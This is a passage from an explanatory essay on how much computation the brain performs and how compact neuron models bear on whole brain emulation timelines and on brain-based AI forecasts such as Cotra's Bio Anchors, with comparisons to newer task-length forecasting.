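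1. Record the circuit's inputs and outputs, and fit the model.
2. Silence the circuit in a living animal.
3. Feed the model the inputs that the circuit would have received.
4. Make the output fibres fire as the model predicts, each one separately and at the right time.
5. Check whether the cells downstream respond as before, and whether the animal behaves as before.

Such an experiment could also show how accurate a model has to be, which is one of the choices that compressibility depends on. The experimenter could try steadily less accurate models and note the accuracy at which the animal's behaviour starts to suffer. If a model that predicts 60 percent of the explainable variance works as well as a better one on every task, the missing 40 percent doesn't matter for those tasks.

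Sheila Nirenberg and Chethan Pandarinath came close to this in blind mice in 2012. They gave the mice's ganglion cells a light-sensitive protein, used a linear-nonlinear model of the retina to convert images into firing patterns, and drove the cells with matching pulses of light. The mice could then follow drifting stripes with their eyes. But models of this type predict responses to natural scenes badly, so following stripes is evidently too easy to show that a model is complete. That would take a task that depends on the retina's finer abilities, such as spotting a camouflaged predator.

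Retinal prostheses for people are further from a replacement test. Meister told Open Philanthropy in 2019 that after 30 years of work, their users were still functionally blind, unable to tell letters apart unless a letter filled the whole visual field. He didn't blame the models, saying researchers in the field generally agree that they could compute suitable spike trains if they could connect to the optic nerve fibres one by one. But each electrode stimulates many fibres at once, the surgeon can't know in advance which cell types they belong to, and the device can't get data into the eye fast enough.

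Results have improved since then. In a trial that Frank Holz and colleagues reported in 2025, an implant called PRIMA meaningfully sharpened the vision of 26 of the 32 people tested after a year. All 32 had lost their central vision to macular degeneration, and many could read letters and words again. But PRIMA replaces only the lost photoreceptors. It stimulates the surviving bipolar cells, and the patient's own retina does the rest of the processing. To test a model of the whole retina, an implant would have to bypass those cells and control each ganglion cell separately.

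## What follows for forecasts based on the brain

Two kinds of forecast depend on how much computation the brain does. Emulation forecasts predict when someone could scan a brain and run it as software. AI forecasts use the brain's FLOP/s to estimate how large an artificial system must be to match a person, and how much computation training it would take. Neuron models that need less computation affect the two kinds of forecast differently.

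### When a computer could run a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough processing power for each of their levels of detail. They used two trends in operations per dollar, which grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
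|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5: compartments | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6: also metabolites | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

The last column seems to contain an error. It starts from a price of $1 million for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, but Roadrunner, the machine that reached that speed that year, cost about $100 million. Correcting this moves every date in the column about seven years later, so 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would cost $1 million in 2026.

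Larger budgets bring the forecast dates forward, so the forecasts can be checked against what happened. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer. That sum would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2016 on the corrected supercomputer trend and in 2024 on the slower one. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024, which is close to the slower trend's forecast.

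These dates are for when hardware becomes available, and having the hardware for level 4 has not produced an emulation. Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion point neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated its wiring from brain images with a resolution of 3 millimetres, so it does not reproduce the connections between neurons in any real brain.

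### Where a compact model helps an emulation

Building an emulation from a scan takes roughly five steps:

1. Preserve a brain, then image it finely enough to see every synapse.
2. Trace each neuron through the images and list its connections.
3. Work out from the images how each cell and synapse behaves.
4. Run all the cell models together, connected to a real or simulated body.
5. Change the synapses as the emulation learns.

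Compressibility mainly reduces the computation needed in step 4. It could also make step 1 easier, since a simpler cell model has fewer settings, so the scan would need to measure fewer kinds of molecule.

Compressibility does little to help with step 3. Cowley and colleagues' compact V4 models depend on recordings from living monkeys, and a brain sliced for imaging has no activity to record. Even with recordings, a small network can be hard to find if it exists. The V4 models also predict responses directly from images, whereas building an emulation requires knowing what each cell does with the spikes it receives.

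Spieler and colleagues' Branch-ELM is closer to what an emulation needs, because it predicts one cell's output from its synaptic input. It also suggests that a team could build a detailed simulation of each cell from the scan, train a small network to imitate it, and then run only the small network. But the detailed simulation would still need each cell's channel densities and synaptic strengths, which images don't reliably show. For example, some synapses lack the receptors to pass on a normal signal but look like working ones under an electron microscope.

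Researchers hope to learn the rules that connect structure to behaviour from animals in which they can measure both. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 study of mouse cortex in which a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a more ambitious project, in which researchers recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the researchers have not finished tracing the neurons.

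Step 5 may be harder still. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that imaging synapses in enough detail destroys the tissue, so nobody can follow the same synapses over several days of learning. It predicts that slightly wrong learning rules would leave an emulation coherent at first but make its personality and memory drift. The company Eon Systems has built a fruit fly model without learning. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), it walks and grooms in a simulated body but can't form a memory. The compact models of vision also have fixed weights, so they don't help with this step.

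### Scanning, data and memory

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main obstacles. Schons now considers biological data the main one.

The memo estimates that imaging a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that light microscopes can see synapses, might reduce that to 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion. Tracing the neurons used to look even more expensive. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust put the human labour of checking a mouse brain's wiring at $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released software that cuts this labour about eightyfold, and Schons thinks a complete mouse wiring diagram could take five years and $100 million. That estimate relies on methods that nobody has yet used on a whole mouse brain. A human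 brain would cost about $1 billion only if the full cost per neuron fell to about one cent.

Recordings of activity are further behind. The best recording from any adult animal covers half the neurons of a roundworm for a few minutes. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain, and notes doubts that it is feasible. Such a model would depend on recordings instead of a complete scan, so it might predict brain activity well without reproducing any person's wiring.

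Memory is the main limit on the computing side. The memo starts from five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human brain, 98 percent of it for synapses. Processing synapses only when spikes arrive, along with other changes, reduces this to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But the computer must still store the state of every synapse, which takes 3 to 5 million gigabytes.

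Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of this kind of arithmetic and has 80 gigabytes of memory. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, an emulation needs about 15,000 chips for the arithmetic and at least 37,500 for the memory. If better cell models lowered the requirement to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 15 chips could do the arithmetic, but the emulation would still need at least 37,500 to hold the synapses. Discarding weak synapses or storing them more compactly would reduce the memory needed. The memo's own range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Sharing filters greatly shrinks models of V4, but it would help less here because an emulation of a particular person has to keep the differences between neurons.

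El Capitan has the same imbalance. Of the roadmap's level 4 requirements, it exceeds the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s but has only two-thirds of the 8 million gigabytes of memory.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons in three to eight years, of a mouse brain in the 2030s and of a human brain by the late 2040s. He thinks the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that, and that the first emulations would combine data from many brains instead of copying one person. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* similarly estimates "a few decades".

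### From the brain's FLOP/s to an AI's training budget

Early AI forecasts derived dates directly from estimates of the brain's computing power. Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and in 1999 predicted human-level AI by 2029. In 2008 the Roadrunner supercomputer reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's later estimate for the brain. By that estimate it was fast enough to run a mind, but nobody knew how to program it to think.

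Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "Bio Anchors", tried to fill this gap by estimating the cost of training. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The main calculation goes as follows:

1. Take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a central figure for the brain, based on Carlsmith's work.
2. Assume that an AI would need about ten times as much, because evolution may have found a more efficient design.
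3. Estimate how many parameters a network of that size has, and how many training examples it needs. Cotra had the examples grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.8.
4. Multiply the computation per example by the number of examples. An example could last from seconds to years, depending on how long the AI must act before anyone can judge the result.
5. Find the year when a developer could afford the total, given cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms.

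Cotra also gave some weight to other totals, such as all the computation a brain does while growing up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) summarises the combined forecast as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Compressibility enters at the first step, and its effect grows in the third. If F is the AI's FLOP/s and the number of parameters rises in proportion to it, then

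training FLOP ∝ F × F^0.8 = F^1.8

A tenfold cut in F therefore cuts the training compute 63-fold. The total compute for growing up falls only tenfold, because it is F multiplied by the number of seconds that growing up takes.

Finding the compact V4 models took far more computation than running them does, which is a reason to distrust the larger saving. The same may be true of the brain's computation, and if so, we could infer little about the training budget from a lower F.

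### Three orders of magnitude, in years

Suppose new evidence lowered the estimated compute needed to match the brain from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Both figures are within the spread of published estimates, though the second fits Carlsmith's preferred range better. They differ by three powers of ten, so the difference in years is 3 divided by the number of powers of ten that a resource gains each year. The table uses growth rates for hardware from Zanichelli and colleagues, and those for AI training from Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which takes them from the research group Epoch AI.

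| Resource | Growth | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s of hardware | 3× every two years | 12.6 |
| Speed of reading and writing memory | 1.6× every two years | 29 |
| Speed of links between chips | 1.4× every two years | 41 |
| Computation for the largest AI training runs | 3.6× a year | 5.4 |
| The same, allowing for better algorithms | 10.7× a year | 2.9 |

Lowering the compute requirement from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would make an emulation cheaper to run, but the emulation would not arrive any sooner if scanning, recordings or memory is the limit. An emulation can't run until every requirement is met, and a project that can afford El Capitan already has 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The apparent saving of 12.6 years assumes that compute is the last requirement to be met.

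Even a much higher computing requirement might not change the date. If machines of El Capitan's class keep tripling in speed every two years, they will reach the roadmap's 10²² FLOP/s for compartment models around 2040, before Schons expects the data to be ready. They would reach 10²⁵, the figure for level 6, in about 2052. On these trends, compressibility affects the date of the first human emulation mainly if Fiala was right that an emulation needs the cell's chemistry. Sandberg (2014) found something similar in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* by running many random combinations of assumptions. Computing power was more often the obstacle when emulation came late, and emulations that came early tended to need less detail.

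In a forecast like Cotra's, the thousandfold cut in F reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of 10^5.4, or about 250,000. Cotra expected computation and algorithms together to improve 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate the reduction brings AI forward by 9.7 years. (Epoch's figure for computation alone is also 3.6.) At the actual combined rate of 10.7-fold a year, it brings AI forward by 5.2 years, or by 2.9 years if training computation falls only in proportion to F.

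The brain's FLOP/s matters less to forecasts the faster AI improves. Recent rates of improvement depend partly on companies spending more each year, which can't continue indefinitely. If spending levelled off, each order of magnitude in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would again shift the forecast by more years.

### Whether brain comparisons constrain AI dates at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) that basing AI forecasts on the brain is a mistake, because brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that human-level AI would arrive once computers could draw 20 watts. The computation an AI needs depends on its algorithm, which forecasters don't know. Yudkowsky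 also expected researchers to find new approaches that wouldn't fit a steady rate of "algorithmic progress", and he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

One reply treats the brain as a loose upper limit. Brains exist, so some system with that much computing power can do what people do, and a developer with enough computation to spend on training should eventually find one. Better ideas would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky answers that a forecaster who expects better ideas shouldn't present the upper limit as the most likely date. His objection seems right, but it applies to how people read the estimate and doesn't refute the limit itself.

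Another reply is that the method worked once someone corrected its inputs. Alexander traces Cotra's error mainly to algorithms, which Cotra expected to become about 30 percent more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200 percent. Cotra relied largely on a study of one old image-recognition task, for which the computation needed fell 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70 percent a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress on harder problems, but progress on the hardest problems was faster. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

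Alexander also argues that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, and that growth in computation has driven most of the progress. But Yudkowsky was right that the forecast dates were too late. He had argued that AI would come sooner, either because existing methods worked quickly or because someone invented better ones. So far existing methods have been enough.

This record supports Cotra's view that computation is a useful measure of progress, but it is weak evidence about the brain's FLOP/s. At the actual rate of improvement, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the forecast date by only about five years, so a forecast with the wrong estimate could have done nearly as well. Alexander makes a related point about the model's options for the length of the training examples. Keeping only the most plausible option hardly changes the model's answer, because the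 high and low options cancel out.

Cotra's own dates have moved in the same direction. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave transformative AI a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Cotra changed the forecast because a less capable system might be transformative, training on short tasks might be enough, and AI had improved surprisingly fast, not because of a new estimate of the brain's computation. Cotra's median has since moved to 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone.

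### Forecasting from AI systems themselves

Cotra needed an estimate of the brain's computation in 2020 because no AI was close enough to human ability to measure the remaining distance. Forecasters can now measure that distance. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses no figure for the brain and starts from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. If that length doubles every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in about four years, after 8.6 doublings, or nearly a 400-fold increase.

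Events since then have tended to shorten such forecasts. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI could often complete very large software projects if the result was easy to check, and predicted faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, which compares a well-known forecast with events, gives two forecasters' median dates for the full automation of coding as 2029 and the early 2030s.

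This kind of evidence has largely replaced brain-based estimates for forecasting dates within the next decade. One weakness is that easily measured tasks may not represent the rest of human work. But forecasters can check this evidence against new systems every few months, while the most disputed quantities in brain-based estimates have been uncertain for decades.

Emulation may now depend on AI more than AI depends on the brain. The memo's author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so emulation would come afterwards. He or she estimates that a human emulation would take at least another year even with very capable AI, because chemical preparation, scanning and animal tests take time. For the same reason, Schons also doubts that AI would speed up every stage.

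The brain's FLOP/s is still useful for estimating how many human-level AI systems the world's chips could run if the systems became as efficient as the brain. The memo puts the stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. If a human-level system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, those chips could run 40 million of them at human speed. If it needs 10¹⁸, they could run 40,000. They could run only 2,000 emulations in either case, because each emulation needs about 20,000 chips to hold its synapses.

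Brain estimates would also become more useful if AI progress stalled, because they could help forecasters judge whether AI systems were still short of computation or were missing something else. Both explanations would remain plausible if progress stalled at a tenth of the brain's FLOP/s, but a stall at a thousand times the brain's figure would suggest a problem with the algorithms or the training data.
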